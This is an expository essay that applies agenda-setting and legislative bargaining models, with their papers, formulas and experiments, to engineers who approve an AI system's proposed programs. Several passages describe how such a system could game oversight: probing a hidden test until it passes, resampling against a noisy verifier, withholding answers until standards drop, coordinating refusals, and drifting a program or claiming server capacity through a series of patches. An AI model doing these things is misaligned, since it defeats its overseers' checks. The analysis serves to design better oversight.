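Publishing the test also reveals information that a human approver could have kept private. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies an approver who can prove facts about her ideal before the proposer makes its offer. Proving her exact ideal never makes her strictly better off, because the proposer can then choose its favorite among the offers she would accept. In the two-approver example with a single attempt, the proposer offers 0.8 if the approver at 0.7 reveals nothing, but 1 if she proves her ideal. She may do better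 by revealing only part of the truth, such as a range that contains her ideal. If an approver does not know her own ideal, the proposer can gain by choosing what she learns, as *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) shows.

An engineer can keep some of her tests private for the same reason, but secrecy protects her only if attempts are limited. Suppose her hidden standard is 0.8 on the line. A system that submits 1, then 0.99, then 0.98 and so on will pass on its 21st attempt with 0.8, which is what it would have submitted if she had published the standard. Each failure gives it a little more information about the test. A person would notice the pattern and might start refusing 0.8, but a fixed test will still accept it.

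### A hundred tries against a noisy test

Tests also sometimes pass bad programs, and even a rare error becomes likely over many attempts. Suppose a test wrongly passes 1 percent of bad programs. If a system submits 100 bad programs and the errors are independent, the chance that the test rejects all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one passes. To keep that chance below 5 percent, the engineer would have to limit the system to five attempts.

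The risk is lower if the system sometimes writes good programs, since one of those may pass first. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this. Let *a* be the chance that a draft is both correct and accepted, and *s* the chance that it is accepted at all. After *N* drafts, the chance of ending up with a correct one is

(*a* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*N*</sup>).

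The first factor is the share of accepted drafts that are correct, which doesn't change with more attempts. The second is the chance that at least one draft passes, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. Here are the results for a test that passes every correct program and 1 percent of incorrect ones.

| Chance that a draft is good | Share of accepted drafts that are good | Chance of accepting a bad draft within 100 tries |
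|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 1% |
| 10% | 92% | 8% |
| 1% | 50% | 43% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 61% |
| 0% | 0% | 63% |

The same test is therefore very reliable when the system usually gets the task right and nearly useless when it almost never does. A system that prefers bad programs could also submit only those, which would put it in the last row even if it could write good ones.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes taking the majority of independent checks on one answer, which makes the check more reliable, from drawing new answers until one passes, which is a form of search. If errors come from chance, such as a reviewer's lapse of attention, taking the majority of three checks cuts the error rate from 1 percent to about 0.03 percent. The chance of at least one wrong pass in 100 tries then falls from 63 percent to about 3 percent. If errors come from a feature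 the test doesn't cover, repeating the test gives the same wrong result.

Errors by AI judges are often of the second sort. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Adding judges can then make the accepted answers less reliable. Suppose a third of wrong answers are misleading, and each judge accepts those 75 percent of the time, other wrong answers never, and right answers 90 percent of the time. If half of all answers are right, 78 percent of the answers that a single judge accepts will be right. A majority of a very large panel will accept every right answer but also every misleading one, so the share falls to 75 percent.

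Attempts by the same system are not independent either. Iyengar reports that the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems in one benchmark 27 percent of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries at each would have solved 96 percent of them. The figure based on its actual success rate on each problem was 61 percent, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. So on the hardest tasks, retries mostly create more chances for a wrong answer to be accepted.

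For this reason, a pass on a late attempt is weaker evidence that the draft is good than a pass on the first. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 50 percent chance that a draft is good, and half are hard, with a 0.1 percent chance. If the first draft passes the test with the 1 percent error rate, there is a 97 percent chance that it is good. If the first 49 drafts fail and the 50th passes, the task is almost certainly hard, and the chance that the 50th draft is good is only 9 percent. An engineer who sees only the draft that passed can't tell these cases apart, so she needs to know how many attempts came before it.

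*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested how many attempts are worthwhile. Language models wrote programs until one passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, and that program was then checked with a much more thorough set. Weaker models' passing programs failed the thorough tests more often, and some weaker models could not match a single attempt by the stronger GPT-4o, however many times they tried. The paper then counted each good program as a gain and each bad one as a loss. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even though the calculation ignored the expense of making them. When the loss from a bad program was larger than the gain from a good one, it was sometimes best not to use the weaker model at all. The bad programs that passed the ordinary tests also tended to be less readable and to follow the requested naming rules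 less closely.

The models are old, and a better generator belongs in a higher row of the table. But the argument about the number of tries depends only on the test sometimes passing bad work, not on the model. The paper contrasts such tests with proof checkers, which never pass a wrong proof as long as the statement to be proved is the right one. With a proof checker, the only downside of trying again is the time it takes.

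### Papers that come back

People also resubmit rejected work. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) models a prestigious computer science conference that accepts papers whose review scores reach a threshold. Reviewers make errors, and authors can resubmit a rejected paper to the next round or settle for a less prestigious venue that is sure to accept it.

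If authors know how good their papers are, they learn nothing from a rejection, so an author who found it worthwhile to submit once will keep submitting until the paper gets in. Suppose a place at the conference is worth five times as much as the sure alternative, and each round of delay reduces its value by 10 percent. The author should then persist with any paper that has at least a 2.4 percent chance of acceptance in each round. If review errors follow a bell curve, this includes papers almost two standard deviations below the official threshold. The weakest of them would need about 40 submissions on average. If authors are so impatient that each delay halves the value, the cutoff rises to 11 percent.

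Zhang and colleagues call the distance between the official threshold and the real one the resubmission gap. It widens when the conference is more prestigious, the authors are more patient or the reviews are less accurate. The conference can compensate by setting its official threshold above the quality it wants. In this simple version of the model, the conference then rejects many papers in each round but eventually accepts every paper submitted.

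An AI system that can produce another draft for almost nothing resembles an extremely patient author, so the gap for a noisy test of its work could be very wide. Zhang and colleagues found that more accurate reviews helped much more than additional ones, and that going beyond three reviews per paper rarely improved the results. In their preliminary analysis, limiting resubmissions and keeping a record of past reviews mainly reduced reviewers' workload and did little for the quality of accepted papers. These measures might help more when software does the checking, since reviewers' workload doesn't limit the number of attempts there, but Zhang and colleagues didn't model that case.

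### When the proposer waits

Proposers can hold out too. A system that prefers its quick patch to its rewrite can submit nothing until the engineer lowers her threshold. Suppose she lowers it from 8 to 5 after one round with no submission and removes it after a second. If the patch is worth 9 to the system, the repair 5 and the rewrite 1, the system does best to wait for the patch as long as an outcome keeps more than about 56 percent of its value with each round of delay. The engineer is then in the position of the seller in Coase's argument, who keeps cutting the price because the buyer won't buy.

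A user can trust an empty response only if she knows that the system writes an answer whenever it can. The random rejection in *How to safely use an optimizer* has the same problem if she relaxes the rule whenever she gets nothing back.

Fischer thinks users would be in a strong position if they could give the same problem to several systems, or modify a system based on its performance. If one system gave an answer that met the strict standard, users would know that the problem could be solved to that standard, even if the other systems gave no answer. But he adds that this fails if every system above a certain level of ability adopts the same strategy. They might do so without communicating if some feature of a problem made it an obvious one to refuse.

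He also suggests that a user could deliberately relax the requirement step by step, ask for outputs she believes are dangerous, and discard them. She would learn something about how common dangerous outputs are from the point at which answers appear, without accepting any of them. This assumes that the system cannot predict which answers she will discard. If it can, it may give no answers until she means to use one.

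## When each accepted proposal becomes the next starting point

In the bargaining described so far, the fallback stayed the same until an offer passed, which ended the bargaining. Laws and software rarely work this way. A law stays in force until another replaces it, so a later bill has to beat the new law. If an engineer accepts one patch and rejects the next, she keeps the program with the first patch. Each approval therefore resets the fallback, and a proposer may use a series of approvals to reach a result that nobody would have approved in one step.

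### One approver who sees everything

This can't happen to a single approver who sees every proposal in full and judges each by her own interest. In the running case, she accepts 0.8, which becomes the fallback. She would now accept any move down towards 0.4, but the proposer doesn't want one, so the outcome stays at 0.8.

However many proposals she accepts, the last version is at least as good for her as the first, because she accepts only changes that are at least as good for her as what she has. The proposer therefore gains nothing by dividing a request into steps, since she would have accepted the last version in a single vote.

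All this assumes she has one consistent ranking of the outcomes. A committee may not have one, even if each of its members does.

### Three voters and a dollar

Suppose three voters each hold a third of a dollar. A setter, who has no vote, proposes new divisions, and a division passes if two voters prefer it to the current one. The voters don't consider how accepting a division might affect later proposals.

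| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Setter | Who votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | |
| First proposal | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 and 3 |
| Second proposal | 0.05 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1 and 3 |
| Third proposal | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.85 | 1 and 2 |

No voter ever votes for a cut in her own share, yet all three end up with less than they started with. In each round the setter takes one voter's whole share and gives a little of it to the other two. The voter who has just lost everything is the cheapest to win over, because five cents is better than nothing. The setter can go on to reduce the voters' shares to (0, 0.06, 0.01), which leaves it with 0.93. All three voters would now choose the original division over this one, but only the setter can propose it.

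The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that the problem goes well beyond dividing money. If policies differ in at least two respects, then for nearly any arrangement of the voters' ideal points, a chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other. A setter who faces shortsighted voters can therefore get whatever it wants by choosing the right sequence of proposals, as Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, explain. (Ali also worked on the leapfrogging study, with other co-authors.)

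For example, suppose three voters are deciding how much to change spending on roads and schools from last year's level. Voter 1 wants no change, voter 2 wants $1 million more for roads only, and voter 3 wants $1 million more for schools only. Each likes a policy less the further it is from her ideal on a chart with roads on one axis and schools on the other. The mirror image of the current policy across a line through any two ideals is as far from each of those ideals as the current policy is, so both voters accept it if a tie counts as a yes.

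The current policy is a $200,000 increase each for roads and schools. Voters 2 and 3 accept an $800,000 increase for each. Voters 1 and 3 then accept an $800,000 cut for roads and the same increase for schools. Voters 1 and 2 accept an $800,000 cut for both, and voters 2 and 3 accept a $1.8 million increase for both. After these four votes, the policy is further from every voter's ideal than it was at the start. Three more votes would bring both increases to $2.8 million.

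This cannot happen when all the options lie on a single line. If the number of voters is odd and each dislikes a proposal equally whether it is too high or too low by the same amount, the majority always sides with the middle voter, so the committee's choices are as consistent as one person's.

### Voters who look ahead

Experienced legislators consider where a proposal will lead. Shepsle and Weingast showed in 1984 that, because of this foresight, a setter who has to fix the whole list of proposals before voting starts can get only policies within two majority votes of the starting point.

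Real setters can usually wait for the result of one vote before choosing the next proposal. This flexibility should help them, but it also means they can't promise what they will propose later. Ali and colleagues study which effect is stronger. Their model has a known number of rounds. In each round, the setter proposes a replacement for the current policy, and a majority vote decides which of the two carries into the next round. Only the policy that stands after the last round takes effect. Voters foresee how later rounds will go, and the setter cannot commit to future proposals.

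A choice is called manipulable if, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another policy that both the setter and a majority of voters strictly prefer. When the number of policies is finite and nobody is indifferent between any two, the setter is certain to get its favourite from every starting point if and only if the choice is manipulable and there are enough rounds. One fewer round than the number of policies is always enough.

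They illustrate this with four policies, which the setter ranks W, X, Y, Z from best to worst. Voter 1 ranks them Z, W, X, Y; voter 2 ranks them X, Y, Z, W; and voter 3 ranks them Y, Z, W, X. Majorities prefer Y to Z, X to Y, and W to X, so the condition holds. The current policy is Z, which all three voters prefer to W. This table gives the final outcome for each current policy and number of votes left.

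| Votes left | From W | From X | From Y | From Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | W | X | Y |
| 2 | W | W | W | X |
| 3 | W | W | W | W |

In the last vote, the setter proposes its favourite among the policies that will pass, which is Y if Z is in place and X if Y is in place. With two votes left and Z in place, the setter proposes Y. Rejecting it leads to Y in the last vote, and accepting it leads to X. Voters 1 and 2 prefer X to Y, so they accept. With three votes left and Z in place, rejecting Y leads to X and accepting it leads to W. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so Y passes here too. Voter 1 votes for Y even though it is the policy she likes least, because she knows a later vote will replace it.

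The voters cannot keep Z, because if it survived until the last vote, voters 2 and 3 would replace it with Y. The setter could even propose W in the first round and win, although every voter prefers Z to W.

The general proof follows the same steps. Call a policy an improvement if both the setter and a majority prefer it to the current one. With one vote left, the outcome is the setter's favourite improvement. Each extra round applies this step once more, because a majority prefers the improved outcome to the one that would follow a rejection. Every improvement moves up the setter's ranking, so the process has to stop, and if the condition holds, it can stop only at the setter's favourite policy. If the condition fails, some other policy has no improvement, and a committee that starts there stays there.

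The setter doesn't have to plan ahead for this to work. In one equilibrium, it proposes in each round whatever it would propose if that round were the last. The result would be the same if the voters were shortsighted.

### When the condition holds and when it fails

Ali and colleagues prove that the condition almost always holds when policies differ in three or more respects and people judge them by distance from their own ideal. It holds even if the voters nearly agree with one another and the setter's ideal is far from all of theirs. The proof starts from any policy other than the setter's ideal. With at least three features to vary, some small step sideways, at right angles to the direction of the setter's ideal, pleases a majority. This step barely hurts the setter. If its ideal is 1 away, a sideways step of 0.01 increases that distance by only about 0.00005. The setter then adds a still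 smaller step towards its ideal, which more than makes up for its loss and still leaves the majority better off.

There is then no finite list of policies, but the setter can still get as close as it likes to its favourite policy if there are enough rounds and voters always break the same tie the same way.

The condition also holds whenever the group is dividing money and no voter has a veto, because the setter can take from one voter and give a little to everyone else. The number of rounds the setter needs is the number of voters divided by the number of votes it can do without, rounded up. With three voters and majority rule, three rounds are enough. If eight of nine voters have to agree, the setter may need nine.

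A setter in a dispute over a single issue therefore gains by adding money or unrelated issues to the proposal. The possibility of payments is enough to give the setter this power, even though voters receive no payments in equilibrium.

The result fails in several cases. When policies differ in only one feature and the current policy lies between the middle voter's ideal and the setter's, no majority will vote to move it closer to the setter's. In the running case, with the middle voter at 0.4, the setter gets 0.8 however many rounds there are. With two features, the condition fails if the setter's ideal lies outside the area that the voters' ideals enclose. When the proposals divide money, a voter with a veto can keep her share.

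How voters break ties matters too, because voters who will lose everything either way are indifferent. Ali and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which three voters side with the setter on ties only in the last two rounds. If each voter starts with a third of the dollar, the setter gets only two thirds of it, even over a hundred rounds. The setter can't break the ties by offering an extra cent, because the voters know they would lose it in later rounds.

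Ali and colleagues suggest that voters might also resist by forming blocs, but they leave open how much this would help.

### If nobody knows which vote is the last

The result also requires a known last round. In *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, Diermeier and Fong (2008) found that when a setter can keep returning to a subject, and the session will probably continue after each vote, voters may limit the setter by protecting one another's shares.

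In their example, three players divide six dollars in whole dollars, and two votes pass a proposal. Player 1 is the setter and has a vote, so she needs one other player's vote. A player votes no only if a proposal would make her worse off.

| | Setter | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting division | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Outcome with one vote | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Outcome with two votes, known in advance | 6 | 0 | 0 |
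| Outcome with no fixed last vote | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If there is only one vote, the setter wins player 2's support by letting her keep her two dollars, and takes everything from player 3. If there are two votes, the setter proposes the same division first. Player 3 will get nothing whether or not it passes. If it fails, the setter will propose it again in the last vote, and it will pass. If it passes, the setter will take all six dollars in the last vote. Player 3 therefore has no reason to object to either proposal, and both pass with her vote.

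If there is no fixed last vote, player 2 rejects (4, 2, 0), because once player 3 has nothing to lose, the setter can use player 3's vote to take player 2's share. Rejecting it keeps the starting division and leaves as much time ahead as before. Player 2 therefore insists that player 3 keep at least two dollars. She does this purely to protect her own share, which is safe only while player 3's vote costs the setter at least as much as hers.

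In larger groups, more voters protect one another than the setter needs to win. With five players, ten dollars and a starting division of (0, 1, 2, 3, 4), where the setter's share is listed first, the setter gets seven dollars if there is only one vote. If the division can always be reconsidered, one possible outcome is (4, 2, 2, 2, 0), in which three voters receive money although the setter needs only two of their votes.

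This restraint on the setter can increase the total gain. Diermeier and Fong also let three players decide how much of a benefit to produce at shared cost. With a single vote, the setter ignores the cost to the player whose vote it doesn't need and produces 50 percent too much, which reduces the total gain by a quarter. If reconsideration is possible, the setter has to compensate both other players and produces the efficient amount.

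The two models therefore disagree largely because of the deadline. When everyone knows which vote is last, the setter can make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer, and voters who reason backwards from it no longer have reasons to protect one another. In the example with four policies, Ali and colleagues show that a setter with unlimited time cannot move the voters from Y to X, because they know it would then move from X to W, and a majority prefers Y to W. With a single vote, the same setter would get X. Ali and colleagues also prove that extra rounds never hurt the setter if everyone knows how many there are, while a process without a limit never serves it better than a single vote. They conclude that a setter without a natural deadline gains by inventing one, for instance by declaring a crisis.

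The model with a deadline fits a budget for a particular year, which has to be settled before the year begins. Ali and colleagues point out that voters need not know the deadline from the start. When they are dividing money under majority rule, learning of it three rounds ahead is enough. An entitlement programme that legislators can revise in any session is closer to the model without a deadline.

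Even without a deadline, voters don't always protect one another. Diermeier and Fong found other equilibria in which the setter chooses at random whom to favour. From (2, 3, 1), it proposes either (2, 4, 0) or (2, 0, 4), and then takes all six dollars. Each voter expects so little that she accepts a small chance of gain. Diermeier and Fong think these equilibria are unlikely in practice, because a majority would foresee the loss and refuse to discuss the subject. But voters can only refuse if they have a say in whether the subject comes up.

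### One setter, several issues

A setter that controls separate decisions can also make its treatment of people in one depend on their votes in another. Dahm and Glazer (2012), in *How An Agenda Setter Induces Legislators to Adopt Policies They Oppose*, give an example with 100 legislators and two proposals, each of which taxes every legislator's district $10,000. The setter keeps all $1 million from the first proposal. It pays $10,001 from the second to each of 51 legislators and keeps the remaining $489,949.

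The second proposal passes because 51 legislators gain a dollar each. The first passes because the setter says that anyone who votes against it will not be among the 51. A legislator who expects the other 99 to vote yes cannot stop the first proposal. She loses $10,000 in the second round if she votes no, while voting yes gives her a 51 percent chance of being among the 51 and cuts her expected loss in that round to about $4,900. All 100 may therefore vote for a proposal that takes $10,000 from each of them and gives them nothing.

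The setter can carry out this threat because it doesn't care which legislators it favours later. Its power is weaker when individual votes are decisive. In *A Carrot and Stick Approach to Agenda-Setting* (Dahm and Glazer, 2015), three legislators each pay a third of a dollar in tax. If they can coordinate to defeat the first proposal, the setter may have to return some of the money to win their votes. When they value the future as much as the present, the setter returns a sixth of a dollar to each and keeps the other half dollar.

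A secret ballot doesn't necessarily protect the legislators. If some of them may lose their seats before the second vote, the setter can threaten to favour newcomers unless the first vote is unanimous. Dahm and Glazer show that even a small chance of exclusion is enough to sway a legislator whose vote won't change the result. Historians describe Joseph Cannon, Speaker of the US House of Representatives from 1903 to 1911, as ruling by punishing opponents, but he did not punish them consistently.

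The threat fails if the second proposal needs everyone's consent, because the setter can't exclude anyone. Entitlements, which fix in advance what people will receive, also leave the setter less to reward or punish with. Legislators who expect many more votes can agree to reject every exploitative proposal and, if one of them accepts one, punish her by approving the next. In the model, this works if there is at least a one in three chance of another round.

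### Patches that build on one another

These studies concern legislatures, but the chain of proposals that defeats shortsighted voters could also occur in software without the AI system planning it. Like a setter that treats every round as its last, the system would only need to submit, each time, the acceptable program closest to what it tends to produce.

Many companies have several people who can approve a change. Suppose an engineer with an ideal of 0.4 accepts a program at 0.8 in place of one at 0. A colleague with an ideal of 0.9 is on duty next, and the system submits a program at 1. He is 0.1 from his ideal either way, so he accepts. The first engineer is now 0.6 from her ideal, up from 0.4 before the first patch. When approvers take turns, one of them can end up worse off than she started, even on a single line, where majority voting could not move the outcome this way.

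An automatic check can also behave like a committee. Suppose it scores a program on speed, clarity and security, and passes any patch that improves at least two of these scores. If all three scores start at 0.33, the divisions of the dollar in the first table describe three successive patches that would all pass. The program would end with scores of 0.10, 0.05 and 0, all lower than at the start. Judging patches by a weighted total of the scores would prevent this, because a total ranks programs consistently. Setting a fixed minimum for each score would also prevent it.

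Teams that share a system could use a veto for the same purpose. If three teams divide a server's capacity and any two can approve a new division, an AI system that tends to claim capacity for its own tools could follow the dollar example step by step. A rule that no team loses capacity without its consent would stop the first step, but it would also let one team block a change that would benefit the whole company.

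A series of proposals can move a program away from what a single engineer with consistent preferences wants only on features she doesn't check. Suppose the program's elaborateness starts at 0.4, where she wants it. Each patch repairs a fault she can see but also adds 0.05 to the elaborateness, which she never checks. After 12 patches it is at 1. If she then starts checking, she would accept anything between −0.2 and 1, because everything in that range is at least as close to 0.4 as the current program is. In a single decision, a change to an unchecked feature makes only that program worse for her, but in a series it also worsens the fallback for every later decision.

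Checking a feature may not be enough if the test compares each patch only with the version before it. A test that rejects patches that slow the program by more than 5 percent will accept 20 successive patches that each slow it by 5 percent, after which the program takes about 2.65 times as long to run. Comparing each patch with the original version would stop this at the second patch.

Keeping that earlier version also restores the engineer's original fallback, but only for a while. As new features and customer records come to depend on later versions, going back takes more work, until the old version is worse for her than the program she wants to reject.

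## The right to amend or counter-propose

An engineer with no old version worth going back to can still limit what an AI system gets if she can change the program herself. In the running case, suppose the approver can respond to a proposal by replacing it with her own ideal, 0.4. Writing that version takes effort, which she dislikes as much as a result at distance *k* from her ideal.

She now has three choices. Accepting a proposal *x* above her ideal *v* leaves her *x* − *v* away from it, rejecting the proposal leaves her *v* − *q* away, and writing her own version costs her *k*. She accepts only if *x* − *v* is no larger than either of the other two losses, and so

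outcome = *v* + the smaller of *k* and *v* − *q*,

up to the proposer's ideal of 1. With *k* at 0.1 and the fallback at 0, the outcome falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and proposer power falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The fallback also stops mattering once it is more than *k* from her ideal. A fallback of −0.2 would let the proposer reach 1 if she could only accept or reject, but with the right to counter-propose the outcome stays at 0.5.

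The formula resembles the one for an engineer who rejects a program and writes another from scratch. Amending usually takes less work, because she keeps the parts of the proposal she likes.

The right works without being used. When the proposer offers 0.5 and the approver accepts, the right has influenced the offer, but a count of counter-proposals would miss this effect. Counter-proposals appear when the proposer misjudges *k*. If *k* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, an offer of 0.5 always passes, while an offer of 0.7 passes half the time and otherwise becomes 0.4. The proposer offers 0.7 because it averages 0.55, and an approver with the lower cost changes it to 0.4.

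The bound assumes that every step away from 0.4 bothers her equally. If her loss is instead the square of the distance, small misses hardly bother her, and she accepts proposals farther from 0.4 to avoid the work of making a counter-proposal. If that work is a sixteenth as bad for her as the fallback, the proposer keeps a quarter of its old power.

### Laws written by petition

Some American states let citizens draft a law, collect signatures and put it to a vote without the legislature's consent. These ballot initiatives give voters a way to counter-propose, but the people who pay for the campaign may want something quite different from what the median voter wants.

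Suppose the legislature passes a law at 0.5, the middle voter wants 0.4, and a taxpayers' group wants 0. The group can propose 0.3 in an initiative and win, because the middle voter likes 0.3 as much as 0.5. The group is then an agenda setter too, with the legislature's law as the fallback. If the campaign is worth its cost to the group only when it moves the law by more than *k* = 0.1, the legislature can discourage it by passing 0.45, because an initiative could then get no lower than 0.35. The threat of an initiative keeps the legislature's law within half of *k* of what the middle voter wants.

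A legislature that doesn't know what its voters want may overreact to the threat of a counter-proposal. Suppose it wants 0.4 and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the middle voter wants 0.2 and a 40 percent chance that she wants 0.4. The group knows which is true, and its costs are negligible. If the legislature passes 0.4 and the voter wants 0.2, the group can propose 0 and win. The legislature therefore expects to miss its ideal by 0.24 if it passes 0.4. If it passes 0.2, the group can't gain from a counter-proposal, and the legislature misses by only 0.2. So it passes 0.2. If the voter actually wanted 0.4, she loses the law she would have liked best because of the threat.

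The number of initiatives is a poor measure of how the right to propose them affects laws, because a legislature may change its law to prevent an initiative. A fair test has to compare laws in places with and without that right.

### Dividing a dollar when anyone may propose next

In David Baron and John Ferejohn's 1989 model, a legislature of *n* members divides a dollar by majority vote, and a lottery with equal chances picks the proposer. Under the closed rule, members vote on the proposal immediately, without amendments. If it fails, a new lottery is held, and the dollar shrinks to a fraction δ of its previous value.

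Before a lottery every member has the same prospects, so each can expect 1/*n* of the dollar, which is worth δ/*n* now. A member therefore accepts any share of at least δ/*n*. The proposer needs (*n* − 1)/2 votes besides its own, gives each of those members δ/*n* and the rest nothing, and keeps

1 − δ(*n* − 1)/(2*n*).

When three members divide a dollar by majority vote and don't mind waiting (δ = 1), the proposer keeps two thirds, one member gets a third and the other gets nothing. A setter with a permanent monopoly on proposals could keep the whole dollar if refusal left everyone with nothing. Here, a member who refuses may get to propose next, so the proposer has to offer more to win a vote. It still keeps two thirds because it needs only one vote besides its own, whereas it would keep only a third if all three had to agree.

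The calculation assumes that members follow the same plan in every round, regardless of what happened before. If patient members can reward and punish one another for earlier votes, any division of the dollar can be an equilibrium.

### When another member may rewrite the proposal

Under Baron and Ferejohn's open rule, a second lottery after the proposal picks another member, who may second the proposal, which brings an immediate vote, or amend it, which causes a round of delay. Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, analyse a simpler version in which an amendment replaces the proposal at once. They show that their main results carry over to the version in which members vote between the proposal and the amendment.

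For three very patient members, their equations reduce to a few lines. The proposer keeps *X* and offers *Y* to one member and nothing to the other. Let *V* be the average payoff of a member whose proposal is on the table and *W* the average payoff of each other member.

- If the lottery picks the member with the offer, she can second it and get *Y*, or amend it and put herself in the proposer's place, which is worth *V*. The offer must therefore equal *V*, and *X* = 1 − *V*.
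- If the lottery picks the member who gets nothing, he amends, and the first proposer drops to *W*.
- Both cases are equally likely, so *V* = *X*/2 + *W*/2. Somebody eventually gets each part of the dollar, so *V* + 2*W* = 1.

The solution is *V* = 3/7 and *X* = 4/7, so the proposer asks for 57 cents instead of 67, and that proposal reaches a vote only half the time. On average the first proposer ends with 43 cents and each of the others with 29, compared with 67 and 17 under the closed rule. The proposer must offer the partner more because a partner who refuses after the lottery picks her becomes the next proposer for certain, rather than with a one in three chance as under the closed rule.

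In their original model, Baron and Ferejohn assumed that anyone willing to vote for a proposal would also second it. Britz and Gersbach disagree when the legislature is larger. A member may prefer to amend when she has the chance and still vote yes once somebody else has forced a vote, because defeating the proposal would only send everyone back to the first lottery. The proposer can therefore pay a few members enough to second the proposal and buy the other votes she needs for less. With 51 very patient members, seven get 5.4 cents each and would second it, another 18 get 2 cents each and would vote for it but not second it, and 25 get nothing. The lottery usually picks someone who prefers to amend, so agreement takes about six extra rounds on average, compared with the one extra round Baron and Ferejohn expected.

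| Value the dollar keeps each round (51 members) | Rule | First proposer asks for | First proposer's average payoff | Each other member's average payoff | Average rounds of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Closed | 75.5¢ | 75.5¢ | 0.49¢ | 0 |
| Half | Open | 47.1¢ | 9.6¢ | 0.47¢ | 4 |
| Nearly all | Closed | 51.0¢ | 51.0¢ | 0.98¢ | 0 |
| Nearly all | Open | 26.9¢ | 5.4¢ | 1.89¢ | 6.1 |

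When delay barely shrinks the dollar, the open rule nearly doubles what the other members get. When each round halves the dollar, delay destroys two thirds of its value on average, and even the members the open rule should protect do slightly worse. Britz and Gersbach suggest letting a small, representative committee amend freely, then having the full legislature vote on the result without amendments. They don't rule out other equilibria with different properties.

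### What proposers take in the laboratory

Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, tested both rules on groups of five students who divided $25, which lost a fifth of its value each round. Baron and Ferejohn's theory predicts that the proposer keeps $17 under the closed rule and $13 under the open rule.

In the divisions that passed, proposers kept an average of $8.30 under the closed rule and $6.21 under the open rule. An equal share was $5, so their average advantage was $3.30 under the closed rule and $1.21 under the open rule, compared with predicted advantages of $12 and $8. The right to amend reduced the proposer's advantage by nearly two thirds, rather than the predicted third, although that advantage was much smaller than predicted under both rules.

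The difference between the rules grew with practice. In the last five games under the closed rule, about two thirds of proposals left two members with $2 or less between them, and proposers asked for $9 to $10 for themselves on average. Under the open rule, only 4 percent of proposals did so, and proposers asked for $6 to $7. They preferred to offer something to nearly everyone, which made an amendment less likely. About three quarters of their first proposals passed without delay, compared with the half that the theory predicted.

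Voters seem to have judged offers against an equal share instead of working out what they would get by refusing. Under both rules they rejected every first-round offer below $4 and accepted nearly every offer of $5 or more. This made them tougher than predicted under the closed rule, where $4 should have been enough, and softer under the open rule, where a member with a chance to amend should have held out for $6. They benefited from the right to amend but did not use all the bargaining power it gave them.

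In a second experiment under the closed rule, students played 25 games alongside a person who followed a computer program. By the last three games, proposers asked for about $12. The program came close to the theoretical division in three games, offering partners $4 or $4.50, and they rejected it each time. A split of $15, $5 and $5 passed all three times the program proposed it, but no student proposed it.

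Baranski and Morton (2020), in *The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining*, pooled comparable closed-rule experiments published up to 2018. The table gives the average share that proposers asked for in the first round, once they had played at least five games.

| Members | Value the sum keeps each round | Predicted share | Observed share | Observed share when members could exchange messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
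| 3 | All | 67% | 52% | 61% |
| 3 | Half | 83% | 50% | |
| 5 | All | 60% | 40% | |
| 5 | 80% | 68% | 42% | 56% |

Proposers took more than an equal share in every row but less than the theory predicted, and impatience had no clear effect on their demands. People who disliked a failed proposal treated its proposer worse in later rounds, which gives proposers who expect this a reason to ask for less. The working paper found little support for the theory's figures, while the published version, Baranski and Morton (2021), emphasised that most outcomes point in the direction the theory predicts. These conclusions are compatible because control of the proposal was valuable in all of these experiments, but less valuable than the formula predicts.

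### Amendments in Congress

The United States House of Representatives decides bill by bill how much its members may amend. A bill may reach the floor under an open rule, a closed rule, or a rule that lists the permitted amendments. According to the political scientist Barbara Sinclair, cited by Frechette and colleagues, restrictive rules of some kind covered 15 percent of bills in 1977–78 and 66 percent in 1991–92. Leaders had a practical reason for the change, since opponents could use open debate to obstruct a bill, but it also protected what the leaders had written.

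A majority must approve the rule before the House takes up the bill, so members who can't write the bill can withhold their votes until they get a chance to amend it. *The best system is to have one party govern and the other party watch*, a study of the minority party's influence, looks at bills for which the majority's leaders counted votes in advance, a sign that they might need help from the other side. On these bills, amendments more often passed despite opposition from most of the majority party. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that a proposer short of votes has to give up some control of the text.

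### Reasons to forbid amendments

Besides causing delay, the right to amend can stop a proposer from proposing anything. Suppose the fallback is 0, the approver wants 0.4 and a committee wants 0.15. Under a closed rule the committee proposes 0.15, which the approver prefers to 0. Under an open rule she would change it to 0.4, which the committee likes less than the fallback, so it proposes nothing. The closed rule leaves both sides better off because it commits her not to amend.

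The economist Thomas Gilligan and the political scientist Keith Krehbiel defended closed rules by arguing that they give experts more reason to acquire information. In a small example, the approver wants 0.4, the committee wants 0.5 and the fallback is 0. A bill aimed at any point is equally likely to land 0.2 above or below it, unless the committee first studies the subject and corrects for the error. To the committee, doing the study is as bad as an outcome 0.15 away from the one it wants.

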